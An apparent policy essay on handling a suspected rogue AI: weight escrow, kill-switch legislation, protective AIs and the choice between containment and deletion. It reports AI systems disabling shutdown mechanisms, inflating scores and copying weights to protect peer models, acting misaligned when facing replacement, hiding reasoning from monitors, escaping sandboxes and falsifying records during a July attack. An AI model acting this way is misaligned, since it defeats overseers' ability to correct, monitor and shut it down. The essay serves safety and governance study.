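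Companies already sell a service called AI escrow, but for a different purpose. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* explains that a neutral agent stores a supplier's weights, training data and settings, and gives them to customers if the supplier fails or stops supporting the product. This shows that firms will entrust weights to an outsider under a contract. However, the agent releases the weights when the supplier collapses, which is when the custodian of a suspected rogue system should be most careful to withhold them.

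### Anthropic's stored models

The best precedent for long-term storage comes from a policy for ordinary models. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits Anthropic to preserving the weights of all models it has released to the public, and of those it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic cannot afford to keep all of them available, because the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

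Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving the weights of retired models. Some users value particular models, and researchers can learn from old ones. In tests, some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, so Anthropic hopes that preservation will make replacement less threatening to them. Most speculatively, models may have experiences or preferences that matter morally. The company also interviews each model about its development and use before retiring it, and keeps the interview record with the weights. Claude Opus 3 was the first to go through the full process, in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

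In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom accepts much of this but rejects the argument about replacement. He argues that if a company needs a policy to avoid provoking an AI system, it should not have built and released that system. He also thinks the promise should not bind Anthropic if a model proves extremely dangerous.

The policy shows that a leading developer considers indefinite storage practical. *Proof of retention* estimates that storing a model of several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over 30 years with spare copies. These figures are for ordinary cloud storage, and a secure site with guards, auditors and several key holders would cost far more.

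Anthropic's current arrangement for keeping the weights of old models would not be adequate for a suspected rogue system. The company holds the weights itself and aims to keep the option of making old models available again, so the commitment does not include split keys or conditions for release. The commitment also might not cover an experimental model that only a few researchers had used.

### How storage can fail

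Escrow is almost completely reversible for the model itself. If the fingerprint still matches and the software still works, the restored model is identical to the one stored. The running instances' work in progress is lost unless someone saved it separately. The model is also likely to lose commercial value in storage, because developers now release new models within months. A developer that gets an innocent model back after a year can study it and may recover its reputation, but it probably won't win back its customers.

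Theft is the most obvious danger. Haggstrom worries that an outside group could steal a dangerous model's weights, or that the model or a related one could copy them out. Storing the weights offline, with nothing running, makes it much harder for the model itself to copy them. A commenter on *On model weight preservation* compared this with how laboratories keep smallpox samples, and suggested engraving the encrypted weights on quartz glass and burying them. Haggstrom replied that this might make sense in some circumstances, though someone could still steal and decrypt them.

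Insiders can bypass many of the barriers that stop a thief. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warns that a malicious employee could use a well-behaved AI to pass its own weights to a foreign government. A model in escrow can't help with this plan because it isn't running, but a quarantined model could still work with an insider. Split keys limit what one insider can do after step 3, but they don't protect against an employee who copied the weights before then.

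Escrow may be most likely to fail because of undiscovered copies, and responders might not notice the failure. Even a perfectly secure escrow is of little use if an old backup remains on a partner's server. Continued searches for copies should therefore be a condition of keeping a model in escrow, and the developer should keep monitoring for behaviour that resembles the stored model's.

The custodian of the weights may itself fail. thezvi's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* points out that Anthropic's promise ends with the company, and suggests arranging for others to take over if the weights are not yet safe to release. *Do not delete your misaligned AGI*, which favours storing dangerous systems as an incentive for them to cooperate, proposes that surviving AI companies collect a failed company's archive, and imagines someone picking up a backpack of encrypted drives. An ordinary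 bankruptcy would be more complicated, since creditors might regard the weights as the company's most valuable asset. The escrow agreement needs to name a successor and keep the weights out of any sale.

The same essay proposes archive servers that can receive files but cannot send them over the network. Commenters warned that a stored system could still leave another AI free to act for it, and that AI might later take over the archive and release the original. Or an unrelated AI might promise to revive stored systems in return for help from their running copies. These scenarios are speculative, but they are a reason to keep other AI systems away from the key holders' computers as well as from the file.

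A custodian can give in to pressure to release a quarantined model. A developer might want its best model back when a rival overtakes it, and a government might want a model with exceptional hacking skills during a war. The demand could come years later, after most of the people who remember the original incident have left. A fixed waiting period and a published notice before any release would give others time to object. The written conditions for release should also require new evidence about the model, so that an emergency elsewhere alone can't count as a reason to trust it.

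## Who may order each measure, and what protective AIs may do alone

A developer can monitor, pause or lock away its own model without anyone's permission. Outsiders need legal authority to intervene when the developer refuses to act, acts too late, or wants to restart the model before they think it should. Few governments have a power written for this purpose, and the best-known attempt to create one is still a bill.

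### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company, rather than officials, would carry out any order on its own servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

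Under the bill's standing rules, a company would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures:

- throttling the model's speed, its users' access or its computing power;
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities;
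- suspending it;
- shutting it down;
- moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

These measures would apply on evidence of a "credible risk", before anything had gone wrong. But the Secretary only has to consider them, and could leave them out.

An emergency order requires more than a risk. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The order must then be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. A covered incident is any of these:

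- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Waiting for an incident therefore delays a response less than it might seem, because only one of the four kinds of incident on the list requires any harm. The list may even be too broad, since it seems to include an agent that hid a single failed command from a monitor. In that case, only the proportionality requirement would prevent an overreaction.

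A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request counts as refused if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order, so a company whose model was wrongly suspected could have it offline for a week before getting a first answer.

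Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At $20 million a day, a company with the minimum annual revenue of $500 million would lose that much in 25 days, though a much larger company could keep defying the order for longer.

The bill sets no end date for orders and no conditions for lifting them. This is a serious gap in a law meant to produce graduated responses, because an official who is nervous about a model has no reason to revisit the order.

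#### Would the July attack have counted?

The bill's biggest uncertainty is probably its exclusion of "red-teaming or other structured testing", since the July attack on Hugging Face began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

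There are also good arguments that the exclusion would not cover the attack. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. Some of the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exclusion lasted as long as the test did. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack. A clearer exclusion would end as soon as a system affected anything outside the test environment.

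The poor fit may be due to timing, since the draft is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. The date also weakens the concern, reported in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

An order would have added little in July. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on July 20, and the bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident. By then OpenAI had locked the model's weights. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is right about an attack that lasts hours, but an order could still stop a company from restarting a model too early. Thierer also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Any minimum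 standard carries that risk, but no federal law currently requires a working shutdown capability.

Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. Lieu, newly elected to House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January.

### Other powers, and which are in force

The main rival bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model before any incident, on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending danger that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The power would cover development and internal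 use, so it would apply to a model like the one OpenAI never meant to release.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill would require developers to report any escape from a sandbox but let officials act only on large-scale risks. The agents in July did much less damage than the bill's threshold, so an order would have depended on what they seemed likely to do next.

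The bill handles the duration of orders much better than the *AI Kill Switch Act* does. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence, but it would lapse within 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on current facts. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The bill's weak point is judicial review, because courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final order replaced it.

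According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In November Trahan outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but no new text had appeared by late that month.

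An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would keep an advanced system out of use until its developer complies with an Energy Department testing programme, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. This would work more like a licence than an emergency power.

The US government can already take a model offline without either bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models. The concern was how well the models could hack, not that they had gone rogue. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu calls the controls an awkward use of an export law.

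Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. A provider that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start enforcing these rules in August 2026. The article suits a dispute lasting months better than an attack lasting hours, and withdrawing a model from the market does little if only its developer uses it.

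China plans for AI emergencies alongside earthquakes and epidemics. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a national law that divides any emergency into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI services and defined four levels of severity. The committee's guidelines are advisory, but providers of many public-facing models must register the models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic AI risks underdeveloped.

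| Power | Status in early December 2026 | What triggers it | How long a measure lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Kill Switch Act* | Bill in committee | A covered incident outside testing | No limit |
| *FRONTIER Act* | Bill in committee | An imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| U.S. export controls | In force | A national-security concern about access | Until officials lift it |
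| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | A breach of duties or a serious systemic risk | No fixed limit |
| China's AI emergency guidelines | Advisory | An incident, graded by severity | Depends on the response plan |

All these powers depend on officials finding out in time. California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The 15-day limit in the *AI Kill Switch Act* is longer than all three.

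### The case for letting AI systems respond

Even a 24-hour deadline is long given how fast AI agents act. On July 19, agents read hundreds of OpenAI's stored secrets in the hours between an alert and the first forced stops. A protective AI with the power to suspend them might have acted within a minute. It could also watch thousands of agents at once, which no team of people can do.

AI already does part of this work. Hugging Face used language models to detect and reconstruct the July intrusion, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, afterwards called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", as Reason reports. But people there still decided what to shut off. Letting an AI make that decision creates several new dangers.

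**False alarms can spread.** Suppose protective AIs at different companies warn one another, and each mistaken suspension causes 0.8 more on average. One error then leads to about five suspensions in total (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). If each causes one or more, the suspensions may not stop until people intervene. Systems that share warnings should also share the evidence, and a warning from outside should lead to closer monitoring, not automatic suspension.

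**Someone may take over a protective AI.** It needs access to many systems, which makes it a valuable target. July's agents gained administrator rights over a service that OpenAI's sandboxes shared, and taking over a protective AI with similar rights would have given them far more access. The best protection is to give the protective AI very little power. If it can pause an agent for half an hour but can't read the agent's files, grant permissions or delete anything, an intruder who takes it over can only cause short pauses.

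**A defensive step can look like an attack.** One company's protective AI might probe a suspicious agent that belongs to another company. The second company's protective AI might treat the probe as an intrusion and block the first company's systems, making the first AI more suspicious. Both AIs would have followed their instructions, and each company's logs would show that the other started the conflict.

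**The defender may side with the suspect.** This danger sounds the most far-fetched, but researchers have tested it directly.

### Experiments on AI systems protecting one another

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight leading models routine tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown. In one, the model graded work by the other AI that deserved a low score, knowing that a low score would lead to that AI's removal. In another, the model had to clear files from a server that held the other AI's weights. The researchers didn't ask the models to protect the other AI and told them only how well it had worked with them before.

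All eight models sometimes protected the other AI. They inflated its scores, switched off the shutdown mechanism, behaved well only when they believed someone was watching, or copied its weights to another server. The rate reached 99% in some conditions and was higher for a cooperative partner, though the models also protected partners they recognised as uncooperative. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time when it knew of a peer, but rarely did so alone, according to *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, the research centre behind the study.

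The researchers use "peer-preservation" only as a label for the behaviour, without claiming that the models have real intentions. They told Fortune that the cause might be a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". A replication on LessWrong, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, supports the first explanation. It confirmed the effect in five models, then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Four models protected the employee about as often as they had protected the AI.

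These results are less alarming than evidence of a conspiracy, but they still matter because a protective AI that is reluctant to harm anyone may hesitate over a suspension, whatever its reason. When one model, Kimi K2.5, wrongly copied weights, its written reasoning almost always included an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification, so simple confusion doesn't explain the behaviour.

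It is unclear how far the results apply to real protective AIs, because the models were doing ordinary office tasks and had no assignment to guard against other AIs, and most of them have since been replaced by newer models. The replication's figures for Gemini 3 Flash also differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points, possibly because Google had changed the model. However, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the original researchers, reproduced the behaviour inside two ready-made agent tools, so the behaviour doesn't depend on an artificial laboratory setup. Some Claude models openly refused the task on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. An open refusal is much safer than a falsified score, because staff notice it and can assign the job to another system.

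A shared history strengthened this leniency, so a protective AI should have no record of working with the systems it watches. It could also report only what an agent did and leave the decision to suspend the agent to a simple program with fixed limits. Developers can test for leniency by showing the protective AI the same misconduct twice, once with a warning that a bad report means shutdown and once without.

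### Hunter-killers and digital vermin

Most protective AIs would work inside their owners' systems. In a RAND paper, Vermeer considers two that would operate far beyond them, both intended for a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens people on a vast scale.

Vermeer credits the idea of "digital vermin" to his colleague Edward Geist. These would be programs that copy themselves onto any machine the rogue AI might use and tie up that machine's computing power with useless calculations. The vermin would not have to find or understand their target, because they would work by leaving it no computing power to run on. But they would have to break into computers and rewrite themselves to survive the rogue AI's countermeasures. Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis, but he treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find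 the switch and use it.

A "hunter/killer AI" would track the rogue system from machine to machine and delete it. It would need the ability to break into computers, enough skill to defeat an opponent that adapts, and reliable human control. Vermeer suspects that this level of skill may be incompatible with reliable control. A hunter that must wait for approval, avoid certain machines and explain its actions could lose to an opponent without those limits. If its makers remove the limits, they will have released a second system that spreads by itself, resists removal and is outside human control.

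The hunter's makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to run on whatever machines it could steal. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control, if skill in such a contest depends on computing power.

Neither digital vermin nor a hunter should be used against a system that is only suspected of going rogue. Digital vermin would disable innocent people's computers, and a version that rewrote itself could lose its kill switch. A hunter deletes what it finds, so a mistake about the target is permanent on every machine it reaches.

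A protective AI that hunts rogue systems needs the dangerous freedom to break into computers only where it lacks permission to enter. If cloud providers and large companies agreed in advance to let a shared tool search their machines, it could look for known weights, suspend any match and notify the owner. The tool would miss machines whose owners had not agreed, which are probably where a rogue system would hide, but it would leave a much smaller area to search by other means.

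### A rule based on reversibility

Who may order a measure should depend on how easily people can undo it. A protective AI may take brief measures alone if they expire automatically and leave a record it can't alter. People must approve anything that lasts. The *FRONTIER Act* separates provisional from final orders on a similar principle, though on a scale of days rather than minutes.

Brief steps can still do permanent harm. A pause of one minute may be trivial for a research agent and fatal for software that controls a ventilator. The rule therefore needs a list of systems that a protective AI may never interrupt, only report. With that exception, authority might look like this:

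| Measure | What a protective AI may do alone | Who decides whether it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Start it | Staff on call |
| Narrower permissions | Remove risky tools for a few hours | Staff on call |
| Pausing one instance | Pause it for up to 30 minutes | Staff on call |
| Pausing every instance | Only on a trigger that people set beforehand | Senior safety staff |
| Cutting one cluster's network | Only on a trigger that people set beforehand | Senior safety and security staff |
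| Cutting off a region | Nothing | Government, with the operators |
| Quarantine or escrow | Nothing | The developer's leaders, with outside review |
| Elimination | Nothing | Several independent bodies together |

#### An attack faster than people can decide

Suppose an agent starts with one compromised machine, and the number it controls doubles every five minutes. If a person needs half an hour to understand the alert, the agent will control 64 machines by then. A protective AI that pauses the agent after a minute prevents almost all of this spread.

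But the pause expires after 30 minutes, and the attack resumes if nobody has answered the alert. This could realistically happen, since OpenAI's staff took more than two hours to stop an escaped model in September. If the protective AI extends the pause, it has imposed a lasting measure on its own authority.

People can approve some lasting measures in advance, so that the protective AI applies a decision they have already made. A developer could decide that a research agent caught using stolen credentials stays paused until a person clears it, while a customer-service agent returns to work with fewer permissions. This works only if people define the trigger narrowly, because a trigger like "any suspicious behaviour" would leave the decision to the AI.

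The rule fails when the only measure that would work is both immediate and irreversible. If only blacking out a city within seconds could stop an attack, a protective AI that obeyed the rule would let the attack continue. But an AI with permission to black out a city could also do so by mistake, and false alarms are far more common than such attacks.

#### Short pauses that add up to a ban

A protective AI could also obey every time limit and still shut a system down for good. If it repeatedly pauses an agent for 30 minutes and releases it for one minute, the agent is offline about 97% of the time, even though no single step needs approval.

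A limit on total pause time solves most of this problem. If a protective AI may pause a system for no more than 60 minutes in any 24 hours, the system loses at most about 4% of its time. The limit has to count pauses by every protective AI, or two of them could take turns. It also has to count pauses of other instances doing the same job, or an AI could shut down a whole service by pausing each instance once. A second pause should require new evidence, as the *FRONTIER Act* requires materially different facts for a second provisional order.

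Attackers could exploit the limit by provoking two false alarms and then starting the real attack. Reaching the limit should therefore page a senior person at once, and the developer should decide beforehand whether the suspected system keeps running until that person answers.

People can fail the same test. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, one provisional order, one final order and three renewals could keep a model offline for up to 405 days, though the Secretary would need a new finding for each renewal. An order under the *AI Kill Switch Act* could last just as long without anyone making a second decision.

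### Acting against a system that someone else runs

Outsiders have fewer options because only the operator can take the milder measures of narrowing a system's permissions or pausing it and saving its state. A company under attack can block the system's traffic, preserve evidence, warn the operator and ask the cloud provider or the government to step in. It generally can't break into the operator's computers to stop the attack, since American law makes unauthorised access a crime and has no general exception for self-defence. The company's protective AI should have no wider rights than the company does. The AI may act alone at the edge of the company's network, but not beyond it.

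Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that the major powers already face what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). They expect that if one state came close to building an AI that could dominate the others, or that might escape its control, its rivals would sabotage the project. The steps would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical strikes on data centres. The three want governments to make this escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody misreads a limited step as the start of a war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

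MAIM's graduated response goes straight from spying to attack, with no milder steps in between. Covert sabotage also works badly as a warning, because the target may not know that anyone has sent one. Engineers who find that something has been corrupting a training run could blame a bug, a foreign government or their own model. If they wrongly blame the model, they may lock it away while the intruder stays in the network.

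Critics doubt that rivals could know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold calls this an "observability problem", because a state may miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one that looks dangerous. Nuclear deterrence had a clear trigger, the launch of a weapon, while AI progress is gradual and mostly hidden. Destroying a data centre also doesn't destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Defenders of MAIM can reply that states will be tempted to sabotage one another whether or not anyone approves, so agreed steps are safer than improvised ones. That is a fair argument for clear communication, but it doesn't show that sabotage would work.

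Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States instead concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops, and on keeping decision-makers' long-term options open, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. Stronger defences and backup systems would fit these aims, and a country can build them without touching anyone else's computers.

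MAIM is a poor fit for a suspected rogue AI because it is meant to deter a government that wants its project to succeed, and a government that has lost control of a system usually wants to stop it too. In Smith and colleagues' crisis exercise, players concluded that they would need China's help against rogue agents. The first step should therefore be to tell the operator, share the evidence and ask for a pause that outsiders can verify. Harsher steps make sense only if the operator refuses or can't act. People should decide on each of them, because two protective AIs with permission to retaliate could go from probing to open cyberattack before either government had read the first alert.

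## Whether containment can replace elimination

If several independent bodies must agree before anyone deletes a model, they need a way to decide when deletion is worth it. Containment leaves a dangerous system in existence, and each year gives it another chance to escape. Deletion removes that risk for the copies it reaches, but it can't be undone if it turns out to be a mistake.

### The case for deletion

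Unlike deletion, which has to succeed only once, storage has to remain secure for as long as the model is kept. Someone can steal the model or bribe its custodians, or the custodians can make a lawful but foolish decision to release it. A system that runs in quarantine may also persuade its custodians to make a mistake.

Time helps thieves in some ways. Computing power gets cheaper, so a model that needs a data centre today might run on a few machines in ten years. A thief who copies the encrypted file now can also wait for someone to find a weakness in the encryption. But defenders will have better AI systems by then, and a model from 2026 may be weak by comparison. That helps little if the model can design a pathogen, which would be as deadly in 2036 as it is now.

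Responders may also underestimate what they are storing. Haggstrom points out that people have kept finding new abilities in AI models for months after release, and that a capable model may deliberately do badly on safety tests. He argues that a company should be able to destroy a model at once if it discovers that the model, already in use, can build biological weapons or improve itself. Keeping the weights in such a case might be unacceptably reckless.

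Storing a suspected rogue system can be worse than deleting it, even if the storage is perfectly secure. The economic argument for keeping options open assumes that whoever holds the option later will use it well. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a stored system is innocent, in which case keeping it is worth 100 units, and a 5% chance that a future management or government releases it when it is in fact rogue, causing 1,000 units of harm. The option is then worth 20 − 50 = −30 units, so deleting the weights would be better because it prevents a later release.

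### Neutralising the threat first

Gruetzemacher holds that containment must last until someone has neutralised the threat, which does not always require deletion. After an accident, it may be enough to disable the mechanism that let many agents trigger one another. He suggests that data centres then restart in a diagnostic "safe mode" and stay in it until staff have checked that the danger is over.

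A hostile system is much harder to neutralise. It may still be running in containment, and may use the same deception that helped it escape against the people trying to remove it. It will also have learned from its first attempt. Even a system that hid no dormant copies could restart automatically, for instance if a server launches the same programs whenever its power returns.

According to Gruetzemacher, leaving some of the containment in place indefinitely is sure to work. A country could restore its power but keep its networks disconnected, or replace its networks and computers altogether. The rogue system would probably stay quiet in the meantime, and people would be very tempted to reconnect. He doubts that anyone would persist with this unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

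This objection applies to a system at large on machines that people need. Containing such a system indefinitely is unrealistic, because the harm from keeping a country offline grows every day. Indefinite containment is affordable for a model whose only copies are in a vault, since storing an encrypted file costs a few hundred dollars a year, plus guards and auditors.

### What the undecidability proof shows

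*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that nobody can contain a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person, because of a mathematical limit on what computers can calculate.

The halting problem limits containment. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

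Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a control strategy that prevents a system from acting when it would harm people and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a test, Harm(R, D), that always gives the right answer about a program R and an input D. They prove that no such test exists:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something that harms people.
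3. HaltHarm causes harm if and only if T stops.
4. A test that was right about every program would be right about HaltHarm, so it would reveal whether T stops.
5. Turing proved that nothing can reveal this for every T and I, so the test cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a test that has to be right about *every* program. People can often work out what a particular program will do. The paper cites a related problem, the "busy beaver", that shows this. The problem is to find how much a tiny abstract computer can write before it stops, and no general method can solve it. In 2016, researchers believed that about 40 such machines with five internal states would run forever, but could not prove it. In 2024, a group of mostly amateur mathematicians settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

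A controller can also avoid the difficulty by refusing whenever it is unsure. It could simulate each program for a million steps and permit only those that finish harmlessly in that time. If the simulation is accurate, this blocks every harmful program, along with some slow, harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues would not count this as containment, because their definition requires the controller to let every harmless program run. But responders to a suspected rogue system can refuse everything. If the weights are encrypted on a disconnected drive, there is no running program whose behaviour they need to predict.

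The proof depends on isolation. The program HaltHarm must do no harm while it is running T, which Alfonseca and colleagues justify by noting that a Turing machine, the abstract computer in the proof, is isolated from the outside world. Real quarantines are less completely isolated, but the ways they fail are unrelated to the theorem.

The result matters more for releasing a model than for storing it. No general test can certify that an arbitrary program will never harm anyone, so custodians who wait for an absolute guarantee before releasing a model may wait forever. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already run billions of programs without a guarantee and are confident enough for practical purposes, but they doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. Engineers can formally prove that some restricted software, such as train-scheduling programs, is safe,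 but these methods do not extend to a system that takes in the state of the whole world.

### Models that resisted containment in 2026

Recent experience gives more reason to worry about containment than the mathematics does. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said rapid advances had made unreleased models "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

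OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it.

Anonymous sources who describe no particular test can't establish how often containment fails. Their account also doesn't distinguish models that escaped an isolated environment from models that disobeyed inside one. But it is consistent with public reports. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported that a model escaped from its sandbox.

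These were all running models. An unreleased model can also be in use inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but was using "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The evidence therefore counts against quarantine, especially when the model has tools, but hardly at all against escrow. A developer that can't contain a running model should stop running it, and deletion becomes necessary only if nobody can be trusted to leave it switched off.

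### The copy that nobody found

Deletion and storage have a common weakness, because both work only on copies that responders have found, and OpenAI missed a checkpoint in July.

Let q be the chance that an unknown copy exists, and assume that any such copy eventually returns to use. Let λ be the chance each year that the stored copy escapes. The chance that the system returns within T years is then

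- with deletion: q
- with storage: 1 − (1 − q)(1 − λ)^T

The second formula multiplies the chance that no unknown copy exists by the chance that the stored copy stays contained for all T years, then subtracts the result from 1. The table uses an invented λ of 1%.

| Chance of an unknown copy | Delete now | Store 2 years, then delete | Store 10 years | Store 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 31% | 37% | 74% |
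| 10% | 10% | 12% | 19% | 67% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 64% |

Deletion always carries the lower risk, but how much it helps depends on q, the chance that an unknown copy exists. If q is 30%, storing the system for ten years instead of deleting it raises the risk by about a fifth. If q is 1%, storage raises the risk tenfold. Deletion therefore helps most when responders have found every copy. It helps least when a system has already spread, although that is when frightened people are most likely to demand it.

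Better custody narrows the gap. In the earlier example, splitting keys among independent holders gave a λ close to 0.1%. If λ is 0.1% and q is 1%, ten years of storage carries a risk of 2% instead of 10%. However, nobody knows the true value of λ, because nobody has kept a dangerous model in escrow long enough to measure it.

Storing such a model forever is a poor plan because any constant yearly risk of escape, however small, makes escape almost certain eventually, as the last column shows. A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested keeping the model offline in a maximum-security facility, letting safety researchers study it, and setting a date for permanent deletion. Two years of study would add at most two percentage points to the risk in the table.

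Storage may also help against copies that escaped. Researchers can test whether their detectors recognise the stored model and study it for weaknesses. If q is 30%, storing the model for ten years would be no riskier than deleting it, provided this work let defenders stop an unknown copy a quarter of the time. If q is below about 10%, even a perfect defence against unknown copies would not offset the risk of keeping a known one.

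### When there is no single model to delete

Sometimes a dangerous ability belongs to a group of models rather than to any one of them. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "patchwork" system, in which many specialised agents together can do what none of them can do alone. In their example, one agent divides up the work of writing a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth analyses them.

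If such a network did something harmful, responders could delete the search agent's model, but the coordinating agent might hire another. Deleting the coordinator would probably work better, though Tomašev and colleagues think a network could work without one if its agents traded skills directly. Some participants might also be people doing small paid tasks. Responders would do better to break the connections between the agents, which stops the group and leaves each model available for harmless work. They would then have to keep the agents apart, or the group might form again.

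A weaker version of this problem arose in July. Agents running on three different OpenAI models misused access they should not have had, so deleting the research model would have left the other two in place. The company would also have kept the training methods and data that produced the deleted model. Deleting weights does not stop anyone from training a similar model, and losing the original makes it harder to work out which part of the training to change.

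### Mistakes and lost evidence

A developer may delete a system before evidence emerges that clears it. For example, police might later catch a human intruder who had used the system's credentials, or a second model might behave the same way as the deleted system in the same faulty environment. The records that remain can also be misleading, since agents in July falsified some of theirs.

Storing a model's weights lets later investigators ask questions that nobody thought of at the time. If methods for studying a model's internal calculations improve, investigators in 2030 might learn much more from a model stored in 2026 than was possible in 2026.

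Deleting a model can be convenient for its developer. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the July attack, and the weights of such a model may be evidence of what the company did wrong. A company facing lawsuits could describe destroying the weights as a safety measure, whether or not it believed this. This is a good reason for the duty to preserve weights in the *AI Kill Switch Act*, and for not letting a developer decide alone whether to delete a model.

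Investigators will probably learn far more from the first month of tests on a contained model than from the tenth year, while the yearly risk of escape may stay the same. Custodians who cite future research as a reason for keeping a model should be able to name the research.

### Whether mercy gives other systems a reason to cooperate

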